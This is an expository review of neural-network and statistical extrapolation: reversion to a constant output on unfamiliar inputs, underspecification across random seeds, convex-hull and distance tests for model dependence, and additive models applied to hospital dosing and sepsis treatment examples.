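Many networks include layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an input becomes ten times larger, the rescaling removes most of the increase. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps the network's expected output within a limit that depends on the training data. The same limit holds for every input, however far it is from that data. The paper also shows that without this step, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit.

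The guarantee depends on how training picks the parameters. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that, even with layer normalisation, some parameter settings fit the training data as well as possible but let the outputs grow without limit.

Ziomek and colleagues tested networks with layer normalisation on proteins. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and predicted a structural measurement for larger ones. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On new small proteins, all the methods scored between 0.58 and 0.61. On large proteins, networks with layer normalisation scored 0.50, an ordinary network scored 0.31, and XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, scored 0.27. XGBoost's outputs are also flat far from the data, so its low score suggests that bounding the output is not enough to make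 predictions accurate there. Ziomek and colleagues also note that a network that levels off will be wrong if the true relationship keeps rising.

### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

The findings so far suggest that a ReLU network should give extreme answers to strange inputs. Experiments with images and text often find the opposite. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report that predictions drift towards one particular constant as inputs become less like the training data. They call it the optimal constant solution, which is the single output c that minimises average training loss when the input is ignored:

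c* = argmin_c (1/N) Σᵢ L(c, yᵢ)

The constant solution depends on the loss L. For squared error, it is the average of the training outcomes. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the share of each class in the training data. The Gaussian negative log-likelihood trains a network to predict both a value and a standard deviation, so its constant solution is the mean and standard deviation of all the training outcomes.

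Kang and colleagues trained networks with these three losses on eight datasets. One contained Amazon reviews, and the others contained images, including everyday objects, skin lesions and faces. They then tested each network on altered or unfamiliar inputs, such as images corrupted with noise or blur, sketches instead of photographs, skin lesions from patients in other countries, and new subtypes of a familiar class.

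The out-of-distribution score measures how unusual each test set was. It is the average probability that a simple classifier, trained to tell the test inputs from the training inputs, gives to the correct answer for the test inputs. The score is 0.5 when the two sets look alike and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the constant solution. This happened with all three losses, and with both convolutional networks on images and transformers on reviews.

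Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can mislead. A test set containing only one familiar kind of image would be easy to tell apart from the full training set, though the network might handle it well. The evidence from the reviews is also weaker than the rest. To make that test harder, they kept only reviews the model misclassified, and a model is often less confident about those anyway.

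Smaller outputs on unfamiliar inputs can't fully explain why networks move toward the constant solution. They could explain it for classifiers, because small class scores give nearly equal probabilities, which are close to the constant solution when the classes are equally common. But the networks that predicted a standard deviation gave larger values for less familiar inputs, as the constant solution requires.

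Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the networks' internal representations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. A trained layer responds strongly to only some patterns in these numbers, and representations of unfamiliar inputs tend to match those patterns less well than representations of training inputs do. The signal from an unfamiliar input therefore weakens as it passes through the later layers. If it disappeared at some layer, only the biases from that layer onward would determine the output. Kang and colleagues computed that output and found that it closely matched the constant solution.

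They also prove a version of this for deep ReLU classifiers trained with an exponential loss. Training favours weights that respond to almost a single direction in each layer, so a representation pointing elsewhere produces a small output. If the last layer has a bias, the value of that bias depends on the training examples nearest the decision boundary. It approximates the constant solution if those examples have about the same class proportions as the full dataset, but the proof does not show that they will.

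In two of Kang and colleagues' tests, predictions moved away from the constant solution. One test used adversarial images of handwritten digits, which have small changes chosen to make a classifier go wrong. The network's representations of these images grew larger instead of smaller, perhaps because the changes made the images match the network's weights more closely. In the other test, a network estimated people's ages from photographs with added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. The age estimates rose with the noise, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs had the opposite effect, moving predictions towards the constant solution.

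### Using the constant as a cautious default

If unfamiliar inputs lead to a known output, a designer can try to make that output a safe one. Kang and colleagues tested this with selective classification, in which a system may decline to answer. A correct label scored +1, a wrong label scored −4 and abstaining scored 0. Answering beats abstaining on average only if the chance of being right exceeds 80 percent, since the expected score at 80 percent is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.

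One network learned to predict the reward for each option, and the option with the highest prediction was chosen. The reward was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, any given label is right a tenth of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network that reverts to these average rewards will therefore abstain. For comparison, an ordinary classifier learned to pick the most likely label. The right answer in its training data was always one of the labels, so the constant prediction that best fit that data never involved abstaining.

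On four image datasets, the two systems earned similar rewards when the test images resembled the training images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often and outscored the classifier by a wider margin. It came fairly close to a third system that could use the unfamiliar images to adjust its confidence and set the best threshold for abstaining. The classifier was a weak baseline because it had no rule for abstaining when its confidence fell below 80 percent, and Kang and colleagues don't present their method as the best available. The result shows that two networks with similar accuracy on familiar images can make very different decisions on unfamiliar ones because they were trained with different losses.

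The method also depends on the cautious option having the highest average reward. Here, the researchers knew the reward for every option on every training image. Records of past decisions show an action's reward only in the cases where it was taken, so its average may make a risky action look safe.

### How growth and reversion can both be right

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different meanings of "far". Xu and colleagues make an input larger without changing its direction, while Kang and colleagues mostly change the kind of input, such as by turning a photograph into a sketch or adding noise. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the magnitude of these images can't grow indefinitely.

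Both effects can occur in one network. The basic network in Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis has ReLU units and no biases, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Their proof applies only to inputs of length 1 or less. Suppose a familiar input within that limit gives an output of 5, while an unfamiliar one gives 0.05 because its representation shrinks through the layers. Making the unfamiliar input 100 times larger would raise its output to 5, and enlarging it further would increase the output without limit. At ordinary input sizes, though, the unfamiliar input's output is close to zero, so if the network had a final bias, that bias would dominate the prediction.

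The number of inputs matters too. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that with very many inputs of moderate size, a wide network's kernel is nearly constant. Two unrelated images are then about as similar as any other two. An idealised case shows why this would lead to the average. Suppose each of n training inputs has similarity 1 to itself and c to every other input, and a new input has similarity c to all of them. The Gaussian process formula then simplifies to

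m(x*) = ȳ · nc / (1 − c + nc)

where ȳ is the average training outcome. With 1,000 examples and c = 0.5, the prediction is 0.999ȳ, which is almost exactly the constant solution for squared error. With few inputs, a new point can easily lie in the same direction as some of the training data but much farther out. Its similarity to those examples then grows with its size, and so does the prediction.

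Rocha and colleagues offer a related explanation. They limit their claim about unbounded growth to networks that have no normalisation and can output any number, and they note that class probabilities can't exceed 1. Normalisation and probabilities keep an output within bounds but don't determine where it settles, so they don't fully explain the drift to the constant solution. Kang and colleagues found similar shrinking in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation (which rescales numbers across a group of examples) and with no normalisation. Hein and colleagues' classifiers output probabilities, but they approach a probability of 1 for a single class, which is usually far from the class shares in the training data.

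It is unclear when reversion will happen and how strong it will be. No one has explained why blur and impulse noise had opposite effects on the age predictions. Kang and colleagues also leave open whether reversion occurs in multi-step tasks, including Q-learning, which estimates action values.

Their experiments also don't cover queries like the one in the hospital example. Their reward predictor took an image as input and returned a separate estimate for each option, so an unfamiliar image affected all the estimates together. At (2, −2), the patient's severity is familiar and only the dose is unusual for that patient. If a network takes severity as its input and has a separate output for each dose, its internal representation of this patient is the same for every dose. Because the severity is familiar, there is no reason to expect that representation to shrink, so the estimate for the low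 dose need not revert to an average, however few similar patients received it.

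## Why do models that fit the data equally well disagree, and can one tell in advance?

Suppose the hospital's doctors matched dose to severity exactly, so that standardised severity s and standardised dose a were equal in every record, and each patient's outcome score equalled that same number. An analyst fits a weighted sum, w₁s + w₂a, to the outcomes. Because s and a are always equal, the prediction for any recorded patient is (w₁ + w₂)s, and every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the records perfectly. For a very ill patient on a low dose (s = 2, a = −2), the prediction is 2(w₁ − w₂), but the records determine only the sum of the weights, not their difference.

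| Weights on severity and dose | Prediction at (2, 2) | Prediction at (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| (3, −2) | 2 | 10 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0 |

With weights (1, 0), dose has no effect, while with (0, 1) it accounts for the whole outcome. Both pairs would fit any further records of the same kind equally well, yet any training method returns a single pair. Many methods tend toward small weights, and the perfect fit with the smallest w₁² + w₂² is (0.5, 0.5). An analyst who deletes dose as a redundant column gets (1, 0) instead. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, changes both by the same amount because the two inputs are equal in every record. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its starting value. Starting at (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5), which gives a prediction of 0 for the patient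 at (2, −2). Starting at (3, 0), it ends at (2, −1), which gives a prediction of 6.

When the data don't determine the answer, the model's prediction depends on the training method's built-in biases or its starting point. If severity alone determines the outcome, the right answer is 2, and the prediction of 0 is wrong, though it may look cautious because it is also the average outcome.

In real records, dose and severity don't match exactly. If their correlation is 0.95 and the outcome noise has a standard deviation of 1, linear regression on 100 patients has a standard error of about 0.2 at (2, 2) and 1.3 at (2, −2). More patients would shrink both standard errors, but they are valid only if the true outcome is a weighted sum of dose and severity. Suppose the true outcome also includes the term 0.5(s − a)². This term adds only 0.05 to the average recorded outcome, and a test on 100 patients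 would usually miss it, but it adds 8 at (2, −2).

### Functions that match on a window

The problem isn't limited to correlated inputs or weighted sums. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, point out that for any finite window of inputs, infinitely many processes agree inside it to any chosen tolerance and differ by any amount outside it. They also prove a limit on how well anyone can tell two such processes apart using noisy data from the window. Let ε be the typical gap between the two processes there, σ the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of examples. For any test, the probability of picking the true process, in the less favourable of the two cases, is at most

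Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the limit is 0.52 for 100 examples and 0.69 for 10,000, while a coin toss would score 0.5. If the processes agree exactly on the window, the limit stays at 0.5 however large the dataset grows. The result covers cross-validation, in which an analyst repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, because every part comes from the same window.

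Their main illustration is the sine function and a polynomial that approximates it, the first five terms of its Taylor series:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

The sine and the polynomial are nearly indistinguishable on a graph between −π and π. At 2π, where the sine is 0, the polynomial is about 12, and at 3π it is about 796. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network of tanh units on exact values of the sine between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. Its average error was 0.3 percent of the average size of the sine inside the training range and 156 percent outside it. When they trained the same kind of network on the polynomial, its error outside the training range was 154 percent measured against the sine and about 100 percent measured against the polynomial. The network extrapolated in much the same way whichever function it was trained on, and its predictions matched neither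 function outside the training range.

An identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs, instead of x, had an error of 0.3 percent both inside and outside the window, but those inputs were a very strong hint, since one of them was the answer. TimesFM, a model already trained to forecast time series, produced forecasts close to the sine without any such hint. They were off by 9 percent when it was given the sine. When it was given the polynomial, they were still within 10 percent of the sine and missed the polynomial almost completely.

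These tests used no noise, so the data did in principle distinguish the two functions, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't constrain this case. The tests show that ordinary training didn't make use of the difference. The model that fits better inside the window can even be the worse one outside it. In a separate experiment with a periodic target, they gave a network sine and cosine inputs whose frequency was 10 percent too low. Its error inside the window was 0.004, compared with 0.008 for a network with the right frequency. Outside the window, its error was 0.258, while the other network's was still 0.008.

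### What a random seed can change

Two networks can disagree even if they have the same design and training data. Training usually involves a random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and often the order of the examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on new data from the same source. They retrained models, changing only arbitrary choices such as the seed, and compared them on stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary test data don't cover. The models behaved differently on these tests in every application studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

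A different kind of failure affects every model in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. Ink predicted the diagnosis in those images, so the model that was most accurate on them would use it, and retraining with a new seed would not help. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a sound model would score as well as the others, but nothing in the training procedure selects it. They trace this to combinations missing from the data, the same lack of overlap that makes (2, −2) hard to judge.

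Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 small ReLU networks on only two examples, to return 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. The networks differed only in their seeds. All of them were right at 0 and 1, but their answers in between varied widely. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs made those answers much more consistent. The noise built in an assumption that inputs near 0 behave like 0 and inputs near 1 behave like 1, but it added no observations of what happens at 0.5.

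Larger networks can split into groups that follow different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. Half of the million training strings were properly nested, as in "(())", and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify them correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The test strings had equal numbers of each bracket but in an improper order, such as ")(", so they passed the counting rule and failed the nesting rule.

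All 270 networks scored at least 99 percent on new strings of the kinds they had trained on. On the test strings, most followed one of the two rules almost consistently, with few in between. Which rule a network followed depended most on the number of layers and the use of weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, and the random seed helped determine which.

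A third group of networks classified the test strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used that shortcut on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the negative examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks learned it early in training and later suppressed it, but only on the kinds of string they were trained on. If so, even a complete account of how a network handles familiar inputs could omit the rule the network applies to unfamiliar ones.

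### Distance and model dependence

An analyst can't train every possible model to see whether they agree. King and Zeng offer a way to judge the risk of disagreement from the inputs alone. They define model dependence at a query x as the gap between the predictions of two models that fit about equally well where data are plentiful. Let X* be the centre of the data, or of a large enough cluster near the query. Assume that neither model is infinitely steep, so that moving one unit changes the first prediction by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂. Between X* and x, each prediction can then change by at most its limit times the distance, which gives

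|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · ‖x − X*‖ + |g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)|

The last term is close to zero because the models agree near the data. The possible disagreement therefore grows in proportion to distance.

In the example where dose equals severity, the records nearest to (2, −2) are at (0, 0), about 2.8 units away. The models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a steepness of 1, so by the theorem they can differ by at most 5.7 at (2, −2). They differ by 4. The data include patients at (2, 2), so for a query there X* can be very close and the models can differ only slightly.

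The theorem gives only the maximum disagreement between two models, so they can still agree far from the data, and they can both be wrong. The maximum also depends on how steep a plausible model can be, which the data don't determine. For example, the weights (3, −2) fit the data perfectly with a steepness of 3.6. The theorem doesn't cover models with sudden jumps, such as decision trees. An analyst can use it to identify the queries where the choice of model could matter and a good fit is therefore not enough to rely on.

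The usual margin of error doesn't show whether other models would disagree, because it is calculated as if the chosen model were right. King and Zeng give the example of a linear model in which one more year of education raises annual income by $1,000. The same model implies that 50 more years would raise it by $50,000. The margin of error would be wider for that prediction, but it would still be valid only if the relationship were linear. Searching for a better-fitting model wouldn't help either, since there are no data that far out to test the candidates against.

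### Two tests and a disputed example

King and Zeng propose two tests of how far a query is from the data, neither of which uses the outcome or a fitted model. The first checks whether the query lies in the convex hull of the records, which means that some weighted average of the records, with no negative weights, equals the query. Computing the hull is impractical for many variables, because with n records and k variables it can have on the order of n^(k/2) faces. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find a suitable average or rule one out in seconds without computing the hull.

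The second test uses Gower distance. For each variable, it takes the absolute difference between the query and a record and divides it by that variable's range in the data. It then averages the results over all K variables:

G² = (1/K) Σₖ |xₖ − record valueₖ| / rangeₖ

King and Zeng's rule of thumb counts a record as nearby if this figure is below the dataset's "geometric variability", roughly the average distance between two records. If severity and dose both range from −3 to 3 in the exactly matched example, two patients are about 0.19 apart on average. About 19 percent of patients lie within 0.19 of (2, 2), but none lie that close to (2, −2), which is at least 0.33 from every patient.

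The hull test gives some intuitive answers when applied to political history. The question of what would have happened if Poland had become an autocracy in 1990 falls inside the hull, because the data included autocracies that resembled Poland that year. The same question about Canada in 1996 falls outside. King and Zeng then switched every autocracy in the data to a full democracy and every full democracy to an autocracy, one country and year at a time. Only 28 percent of the resulting 5,814 questions fell inside the hull.

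*When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng, 2007) re-examines a study by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis of peacebuilding after civil wars. The study's statistical model implied that large UN peacekeeping operations with civilian functions, such as overseeing elections, multiplied the odds of success by 23. Only seven wars in the dataset had such an operation. King and Zeng took each of the 122 wars in the model and asked what would have happened if the UN had made the opposite choice. All 122 counterfactuals fell outside the convex hull of the data, and on average only 1.3 percent of the records were near each one.

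King and Zeng then added one term to the model, which let the effect of UN operations vary with the length of the war. The fit hardly changed, with pseudo-R², a standard measure of fit, rising from 0.423 to 0.433. For all but six wars, the two models gave almost the same probability of success under the UN's actual choice. Under the opposite choice, their predictions were almost unrelated. For wars where the original model gave a probability of about 0.5, the new model's probabilities ranged from near 0 to near 1.

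Sambanis and Doyle objected that the added term was not statistically significant and that the two models didn't lead to opposite policies. King and Zeng, in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, replied that the benefit is largest in short wars under the original model, but under the modified model it is largest in wars lasting about 10 years and not significant in short ones. Tests of the added term conflict. King and Zeng report a p-value of 0.001 for its coefficient, but a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the models' overall fit, gives a statistic of about 1.5 from their published figures, well below the usual threshold of 3.84. Such conflicts are unsurprising with only seven operations to learn from, and they support King and Zeng's narrower claim that these data can't settle which model to use.

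### Are the tests too strict?

Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, used simulations to argue that the tests reject too many reasonable questions. They assigned a treatment at random, so treated and untreated cases came from the same population, and switched each case's treatment to create a query. Random assignment is the standard way to make two groups comparable, yet many of these queries failed the hull test, and the share grew with fewer records or more variables. They therefore proposed judging extrapolation by the support of the population instead of by the records in the sample.

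King and Zeng (2009) reply in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that researchers using observational data almost never know the population. If the researchers assume a normal distribution, its support includes every possible value, so no query, not even (2, −2), would count as an extrapolation. Random assignment also makes groups comparable only on average over many experiments, so a small trial could by chance treat only healthy people and leave all the sick ones untreated.

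King and Zeng also reran the simulation and measured the distance from each case to its closest match in the other group. That distance grew with fewer records or more variables, as did the hull test's failure rate. They take this as evidence that the test was detecting a real shortage of comparable cases. With ten variables, nearly all possible combinations of values have no records, even in a dataset of 1,000.

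The two sides are partly answering different questions. In a simulation, researchers know the true relationship, and a model with the right form can predict well far from its data. King and Zeng accept that their tests are irrelevant to someone who already knows the right model, and that discarding cases outside the hull can waste information when some variables are unrelated to the treatment. A failed test is therefore a reason to look for support beyond the data, such as a well-established theory, and not proof that the estimate is wrong.

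The share of switched cases that fall inside the hull depends on how the records are arranged as well as on how many there are. In a survey experiment on attitudes to international trade, with 942 responses, King and Zeng found 98.7 percent of the switched cases inside the hull. A random sample of 122 responses, the same size as the civil war dataset, still had 78.7 percent inside, while the civil war dataset had none.

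### Hulls and densities as warning signs

However, when a network has hundreds of inputs, as many do, the hull test can flag almost every new case and so fail to identify the few that need attention. In Balestriero and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the flagged cases included ordinary test pictures, which image classifiers handle well.

The hull test can also miss a problem. Müller and colleagues' 100 networks disagreed most about inputs between 0 and 1, all of which are inside the hull of the training data. King and Zeng mention gaps in the data inside the hull, which they expect to be rare, as a reason to use Gower distance too. But Gower distance averages over variables, so a strange combination of two inputs may barely change it when there are many ordinary ones. With 100 inputs, severity and dose together can add at most 0.02 to the distance between two records within the data's range.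 If the inputs are independent and evenly spread, that is about as much as the distance between two ordinary records typically varies around its average of 0.33.

A density estimate is a fitted model of how common different inputs are. It can detect gaps and account for correlations, but far from its data it has the same problem as any other model. Under a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95, about 2 in 10³⁵ patients would be at least as far out as (2, −2). Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, the figure is about 1 in 2,000, even with the same averages, spread and correlation. The two distributions give similar figures for the common case (2, 2), 13 percent and 9 percent, but their figures for (2, −2) differ by more than 30 orders of magnitude.

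Under both distributions, (2, −2) is still the rarer of the two patients, and that ranking may be enough for a warning. The ranking becomes harder to get right with more variables. King and Zeng note that estimating the support from a sample is difficult or infeasible beyond a few variables, which is why they chose the hull. Even a perfect density estimate would measure only how rare an input is. In the exactly matched example, the density at (2, −2) is zero whether the true weights are (1, 0) or (0, 1), so we can't use it to tell whether a model's prediction there is right.

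### When an ensemble agrees

Another common check is to train several models with different random seeds, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. If two models predict 2 and −2 for the same patient, at least one must be off by 2 or more. This check would give a clear warning for Müller and colleagues' networks at 0.5, where the hull test gives none. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because models with the same design, training method and dataset can make the same mistake.

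The weights example shows how this happens. Gradient descent doesn't change the difference between the two weights, so the ensemble's spread at (2, −2) comes entirely from the starting weights. If each starting weight is random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.28. With a starting standard deviation of 1, it is about 2.8, so the programmer's choice makes the predictions look ten times less certain even though the records are the same. If training also includes a small penalty on the size of the weights, every member ends near (0.5, 0.5) and predicts about 0, whatever its seed, even though the records contain no information about this case.

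Something similar happened in Li and colleagues' experiment with brackets. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay (60 of them, by the experiment's design) followed the counting rule on the test strings, despite different seeds, orders of training examples and other settings. If the correct rule was nesting, an ensemble of these networks would have been unanimous and wrong. Some networks with more layers learned the nesting rule, so an ensemble of different designs would have exposed the ambiguity. But such an ensemble still covers only the designs someone thought to include, which is also King and Zeng's objection to testing a handful of alternative models.

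Aguilar and colleagues' results suggest the same weakness in numerical prediction, although they didn't set out to test ensembles. Their tanh networks had errors of 156 percent outside the window, with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points over three seeds. The seed evidently made little difference to the size of the errors, although similar errors don't prove that the predictions were similar. TabPFN, a model already trained to make predictions from tables of data, had an error of 226 percent with no measurable variation between runs, because its parameters stayed fixed. In the skin lesion example, too, the members of an ensemble trained on the same images would probably all rely on the ink.

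### Testing at the edge and looking inside

A more direct check is to make the model extrapolate a short way and compare its predictions with real outcomes. Aguilar and colleagues tried this with the sine function. They held back a strip of data just beyond the training range and used it to choose among four ways of representing the input: sine and cosine terms, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and the raw number. In 300 trials, this check picked the sine and cosine terms every time. Cross-validation within the training range picked them 81 percent of the time and a polynomial in the other 56 trials.

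The method worked there because the list included the right representation and the candidates' predictions began to diverge just past the edge of the data. It also needs outcomes from the edge. In the hospital example, an analyst could hold out for testing the patients whose doses were most out of line with their severity. Among 1,000 patients, the largest gap between severity and dose would be about 1, while at (2, −2) the gap is 4. A model could pass this test and still fail at (2, −2), because a term like 0.5(s − a)² contributes only 0.5 when the gap is 1 but 8 when it is 4.

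Li and colleagues tried to predict their networks' behaviour without using any of the unusual strings. They examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that give different weights to different positions in the input. A string breaks the nesting rule if, up to any position, it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In some networks, a head's weights consistently distinguished the positions where this happened, even on ordinary strings. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings. Knowing whether a network had such heads improved the prediction even after Li and colleagues accounted for the networks' settings, such as their number of layers.

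The heads indicated which rule a network followed but did not always cause it to follow that rule. When Li and colleagues disabled them one type at a time, they found that some types had made the nesting rule less likely. The method also required knowing the two candidate rules in advance and having many networks to compare. No one has a similar list of rules for how a clinical model might combine severity and dose. Even if inspection revealed which rule the model used at (2, −2), checking whether patients follow that rule would require evidence from outside the model.

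## When can a model be right about a combination it has never seen?

A model can predict an unseen combination reliably only if some rule links that combination to cases in the data, and the model follows that rule. Researchers have studied several such rules. Each can give accurate answers well outside the data when it holds, but the data often can't show whether it does.

### Three corners of a square

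Suppose a hospital groups its patients by severity and dose and calculates the average risk score for each group. The hospital has no severely ill patients on a low dose.

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 10 | 7 |
| Severe illness | no data | 14 |

An additive model assumes that severity and dose each contribute their own amount to the score, so f(s, a) = g(s) + h(a). Changing the dose then has the same effect at every severity. The high dose lowers the score by 3 among mildly ill patients, so the missing average must be 14 + 3 = 17.

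Other rules give different answers. If the high dose lowers the score by 30 percent at every severity, the missing average is 14/0.7 = 20. If the drug helps severely ill patients much more, lowering their score by 11, the missing average is 25, and the additive answer is 8 too low. That 8 is the interaction, which is how much the effect of dose differs between the two severities. All three rules fit the recorded averages exactly, so we can't tell from the records which one is right.

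An additive model can fill much larger gaps. Suppose there are five levels of severity and five of dose, and doctors give patients at each severity either the matching dose or the next one up. Nine of the 25 combinations occur, since there is no higher dose for the sickest patients. An additive model has nine free numbers, so the average outcomes for those nine combinations determine its predictions for the other 16, including the one for the sickest patients on the lowest dose.

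That last prediction alternately adds and subtracts all nine averages. If each average has an independent standard error of 1, the prediction has a standard error of 3. Small interactions also add up. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5 and the true score includes a term βsa, the prediction is off by 10β. This error doesn't show in the fit, because an additive model can match any nine averages in this pattern exactly. Measuring a tenth combination would test the model, because the model already predicts its average from the other nine.

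*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) gives the general condition. Suppose each severity and each dose is a dot, and a line joins each severity to each dose it occurs with. If the lines connect all the dots into a single network, two additive models that nearly agree on the recorded combinations must also nearly agree on the rest, within a limit that depends on how well connected the dots are. If each severity had its own single dose, the lines would form five separate pairs, and additivity would not determine any of the missing values.

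### How closely the inputs can be correlated

Dong and Ma also prove a version for continuous inputs. It compares a training population P with a new population Q in which each input has the same distribution as before, but the inputs may be correlated differently. Every pair of inputs must follow a joint normal distribution. For any two additive models f₁ and f₂ with d inputs,

E_Q[(f₁ − f₂)²] ≤ (d / λ_min) · E_P[(f₁ − f₂)²]

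Here λ_min is the smallest variance of the standardised inputs in any direction in P. With two inputs it equals 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is their correlation, so the multiplier is 2/(1 − |ρ|). The multiplier is 2 for uncorrelated inputs, 4 at a correlation of 0.5 and 40 at 0.95, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. The components can be curves of any shape, so the result is much broader than one about weighted sums.

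In the hospital with a correlation of 0.95, the multiplier of 40 applies to squared differences, so the typical difference can grow by a factor of about 6.3. If a new policy reversed the doctors' habit and produced a correlation of −0.95, patients like the one at severity 2 and dose −2 would become as common as those at (2, 2) are now. Two models whose predictions differ by s − a have a mean squared difference of 0.1 among the existing patients and 3.9 under the new policy. That is 39 times as much, close to the limit of 40. The limit applies to the average over the new population, so the difference for a single patient can be larger.

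The theorem bounds the model's error only if the true relationship is also additive. If it is only nearly additive, Dong and Ma add a term to the bound for the departure from additivity. With a multiplier of 40, this term can be up to 324 times the mean squared departure. That mean is taken over both populations, so an analyst with no data from the new one can't calculate it.

Without such a restriction, there is no guarantee. For inputs of length 1, Dong and Ma construct a two-layer ReLU network that outputs zero throughout the support of the training data and arbitrarily large values at points some distance from it. Adding this network to one that fits the data well gives another that fits equally well, but the two networks' predictions at those points differ by arbitrarily large amounts.

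They also ran a simulation in which the true function was a sum of two parts, each depending on its own group of inputs. One model had the same structure, with a separate network for each group. The other was a single, more flexible network that received all the inputs. The two models had almost equal losses on the training population, at 0.00100 and 0.00105. When the correlation between the groups changed, the structured model's loss rose only to 0.00118, while the flexible network's rose to 0.01235. The simulation was built to be additive, so it shows how much additivity can help when it holds, but gives no evidence of how common that is.

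An analyst can also use additivity to calculate a range instead of a single answer. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) assumes a limit λ on how steeply each component can change, so a component's value at x can differ from its value at a recorded point x′ by at most λ|x − x′|. If the model has no interactions, the width of the range depends only on how far each input, taken separately, is from its recorded values. A new combination of values that each appear in the data therefore gets a narrow range. If the inputs do interact, that range is too narrow.

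### Treatments given together

Doctors often give several treatments at once, such as the five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor that make up the 25 actions in the sepsis records. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, split the value of an action into one part for each treatment:

Q(s, a) = q₁(s, a₁) + q₂(s, a₂)

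Each part depends on the patient's full state s but only one treatment, so the model learns nine free numbers for each state instead of 25. A treatment's effect can still vary with severity in any way, because the additive assumption applies only between treatments. The method can estimate the value of a rare pair of treatments, but it doesn't help with a dose that patients in a given state never receive.

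Tang and colleagues prove that the sum is exact if the patient's state has a separate aspect for each treatment and three conditions hold. First, each aspect must change independently and respond only to its own treatment. Second, the reward must be a sum of one reward per aspect. Third, the policy being evaluated must choose each treatment based only on the matching aspect. The analyst doesn't need to know what the aspects are. These conditions aren't necessary, since the paper includes an example where all three fail and the sum is still exact. Tang and colleagues also derive a condition that every exact sum must meet, but checking it requires knowing the true probabilities and rewards.

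When treatments interact, the sum is biased, though it may still identify the best action. Suppose two drugs each improve an outcome by 1 when given alone and by 2 + β when given together, and the data contain all four combinations equally often. If the drugs reinforce each other (β > 0), the fitted sum underestimates the benefit of giving both but still ranks that option highest. If β = −1.5, giving both improves the outcome by only 0.5. The fitted sum predicts 0.875 for both drugs and 0.625 for either alone, so the greedy rule gives both when one would have been better.

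Tang and colleagues argue from physiology that the effects of fluids and vasopressors can be added in sepsis. They expect little interference between the two because fluids increase the amount of blood returning to the heart, while vasopressors stimulate the heart muscle and tighten the blood vessels. They warn against the method for drugs that raise blood pressure separately but lower it together, and suggest including an explicit term for interactions doctors already know about.

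They tested the method in a sepsis simulator with three treatments, each either on or off. The conditions held only partly, because antibiotics and vasopressors both affected blood pressure. With data from randomly chosen treatments, the split model produced better policies than a standard one when there were fewer than 5,000 simulated patient histories. With many more, the standard model did better, because extra data reduce random error but don't remove the split model's bias from ignoring interactions. When the data never included the best action, the split model did better than the standard one, which did fairly badly even with a large dataset.

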